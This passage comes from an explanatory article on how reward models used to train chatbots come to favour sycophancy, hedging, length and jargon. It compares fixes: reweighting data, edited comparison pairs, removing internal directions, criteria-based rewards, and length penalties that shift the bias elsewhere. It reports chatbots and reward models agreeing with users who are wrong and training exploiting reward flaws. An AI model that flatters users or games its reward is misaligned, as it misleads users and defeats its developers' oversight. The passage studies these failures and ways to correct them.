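Developers can also rebalance the comparisons they already have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how often users' claims are valid, then reweighting the data so that training doesn't push models to agree with users who need correcting. Suppose users are right in 80% of the comparisons between an agreeing and a disagreeing response, and raters always choose correctly. The agreeing response then wins 80% of the time, and a reward model that can't assess the claims will score it about 1.4 points higher. If the developer counts each comparison with a mistaken user four times, the gap disappears.

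Balancing the data has a drawback when the reward model can't assess claims. If 80% of future users are also right, favoring agreement is a sensible guess, and a chatbot trained without that preference will contradict more users who are right. Balancing should work better when the reward model can assess claims, because it can then predict the preferred response by checking the claim but not by looking for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited their datasets but didn't train models on a reweighted version.

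Another option is to write new comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a particular feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing response. They kept the same winner and trained their reward models further on a mix of these edited pairs and ordinary comparisons from Arena. The training data thus included many cases in which the response with jargon lost.

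The new comparisons reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% of test pairs on average. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. But disagreement rose by 4.7 points for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. People like lists, and the reward models already chose flattering responses no more often than people did, so the new comparisons pushed both preferences too low. Because the procedure can damage an accurate preference, a developer needs to compare the reward model with people first and correct only the preferences it exaggerates.

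These new pairs also differ in quality, since the winner was already the better response. Two versions of one answer, with and without jargon, would isolate the effect of jargon better. But someone would then have to decide which version should win, and that may depend on who asked the question.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

A developer can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Just before the model produces a score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers behind *One Bias After Another* averaged these lists over answers that began "I'm not entirely sure", then over the same answers without the phrase, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that points from plain answers toward hedged ones. They then removed this direction from the representation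 of every response:

h_new = h − α × (p · h) × p

The product p · h measures how far a response lies along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. If the list held only two numbers, 3 for hedging and 4 for everything else, setting α = 1 would leave 0 and 4. The model's last layer then computes the score from the adjusted list.

Before the correction, hedging a correct answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a 1.8-point drop to a 3.6-point gain. When a model had ranked the answers to a question correctly, it still usually scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged one, but when it had ranked them wrongly, it usually scored the hedged version higher. The blanket penalty on hedging seems to have masked this weaker signal of the model's uncertainty.

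The method also worked for length. It raised the accuracy of the Allen Institute's reward model on arithmetic problems from 56% to 76% when the correct solution was long, with no loss when it was short. In the older DeBERTa model, the correction removed a preference for long answers, and accuracy on long correct solutions fell from 84% to 47%, about the same as guessing, showing that the model had relied on little besides length. Across the five models, average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1% after the correction for hedging and fell to 69.3% after the correction for length.

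The effect of the correction depends on its strength and on the model. Fully removing the direction for stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high") roughly doubled the correlation between confidence and correctness in Skywork's larger Qwen model, from 0.18 to 0.39. At one and a half times that strength, the correlation fell to almost zero. In Skywork's Llama version, which was better calibrated before the correction, full removal reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because the direction carried useful information.

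The method had trouble reducing agreement with the user. The next table shows results on one set of reasoning questions. The middle column covers questions that the reward model answered correctly on its own, and the last column covers questions that it got wrong.

| Reward model | Gave in to the user's wrong answer, before → after | Accepted the user's correct answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
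| DeBERTa (2023) | 69% → 65% | 41% → 34% |
| Skywork, small Qwen | 55% → 30% | 66% → 26% |
| Skywork, larger Qwen | 37% → 16% | 57% → 17% |
| Skywork, Llama | 31% → 18% | 36% → 16% |
| Allen Institute, Llama | 55% → 52% | 78% → 20% |

The correction made the models less likely to follow users who were wrong, but it also made them ignore users who were right. On school arithmetic, however, the Allen Institute's model accepted wrong answers more often after the correction (89%, up from 76%).

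Hedges use much the same phrasing wherever they appear, so one direction in a reward model's internal numbers can capture them. A classifier for hedging in Skywork's larger Qwen model scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and only 0.56 after the researchers removed one direction. Sycophancy is harder to capture this way because it depends on whether the user is right. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a reward model's internal numbers whether the user's suggestion was wrong or correct, it scored between 0.49 and 0.77. The reward models therefore seem to have had no separate direction for agreeing with wrong suggestions.

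### Rewards made of readable criteria

A reward model could instead score each behaviour separately, so that a developer can see what earns points. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the document that Anthropic publishes about how its Claude models should behave into 329 criteria. These include overstating certainty and giving excessively harsh feedback. They used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores a response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

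reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

The researchers had the model they were about to train rank responses according to the principles in Anthropic's document, then estimated the weights from those rankings. Although the document discourages sycophancy, the weight on sycophancy was positive for Google's Gemma 3, near zero for a Qwen model and negative for an open model from OpenAI. An ordinary reward model would not have shown Gemma's preference for sycophancy so directly.

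Gaebler and colleagues corrected the weight on sycophancy in two ways. In one, they subtracted points for sycophancy. In the other, they refit the weights so that undesirable behaviours couldn't have positive weights and desirable ones couldn't have negative weights. This constraint prevents a reward for sycophancy, but it may leave the weight at zero, so a developer who wants a penalty still has to choose its size.

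A grader can't recognise sycophancy from one response, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. The researchers therefore had the model answer the same prompt again without the user's opinion and scored how much the substance changed. For example, if a chatbot approves of grapefruit juice only when a patient has called it harmless, the approval is sycophantic.

To test the penalty, the researchers asked the trained models to rate the same poem, mathematical solution or argument twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also shrank for arguments, which the researchers had left out of the training. Some gap remained, partly because the graders made mistakes.

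A fixed list of criteria also limits what a reward model can learn by accident. When Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to the rankings, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained model, while those built from criteria passed on little of it. However, training may exploit any behaviour the list leaves out. The experiments may understate this risk because they only selected the best response from a fixed set and trained on it, which optimises the reward less strongly than training in which the model keeps generating new responses.

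### When one correction creates another bias

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of failure reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias makes training exploit another. Their main example is the length penalty that made a model more confident and less accurate. They trained a small Llama model with Skywork's Llama reward model and subtracted points for each token, a unit of text about the size of a short word:

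new reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

At λ = 8, the strongest penalty tested, a ten-token hedge lowered the reward by 0.8 points. The reward model already gave hedged responses lower scores, so cutting a hedge both raised that score and reduced the penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0–1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
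| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers about a sixth shorter, but it also lowered trivia accuracy and made the model's confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, which suggests that the model had not lost its knowledge. Shorter answers may have left it less room to work things out, so the drop in trivia accuracy need not come from the change in confidence.

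The penalty didn't reliably change sycophancy in this experiment, but it could elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so rewarding brevity could also reward siding with the person.

Standard tests can miss such failures because they score a fixed collection of responses, whereas training produces new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or overcorrects. They construct cases that differ only in the starting model and have identical test results, yet training ends well in some and badly in others. Even a tester who knew the true quality of every response in the collection couldn't tell these cases apart.

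They also retested an earlier correction for length. Across responses to many different prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares responses to the same prompt. In that comparison, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter responses on one set of prompts after the correction, and three of them depended on length more than before.

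None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different starting models, or to select their best responses, and then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting responses. This test can only detect a shift to one of the measured properties.

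Such tests should also resemble real use. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. A model that passes a test without profiles may still flatter a user whose details it has stored.

### Keeping warmth and confidence where they help

These corrections could also make chatbots cold and hesitant, and people have good reasons to value kindness and clear answers. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler et al., 2026) raises a version of this objection. Conversational receptiveness, a way of talking that shows engagement with another person's view, improves conversations between people who disagree. Its signs include validation and a positive tone, which tests of social sycophancy count against a response. When the researchers made human-written responses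 more receptive without changing their conclusions, the tests classified them as more sycophantic. A developer who trained a model to pass such a test might remove the signs of engagement that make disagreement easier to bear.

Isley and colleagues also found a simple way to make a model's responses much more receptive without making it defer more on substance. This fits Cheng and colleagues' evidence that a response can be both kind and candid.

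The remedies differ in how well they preserve displays of warmth or confidence where those displays help. Hindsight ratings can reward anything that improves the result. If a gentle answer helps the woman whose dog died get to sleep, and the simulation includes that effect, the gentle answer should get the higher rating. Readable criteria can reward warmth without rewarding sycophancy because the two can be weighted separately. Gaebler and colleagues score excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately, so that a developer can penalise both. After the hedging direction was removed, the reward models preferred plain answers mainly where they had the answer right, which is where confidence helps.

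A fixed penalty is cruder because it lowers the score as much for a useful caveat as for padding. Comparisons in which the response with jargon always loses have a similar flaw, since a pharmacist may want the technical term that would confuse a patient. Developers could instead ask people to choose the better response for each question and reader, so that jargon can win when a pharmacist is asking.
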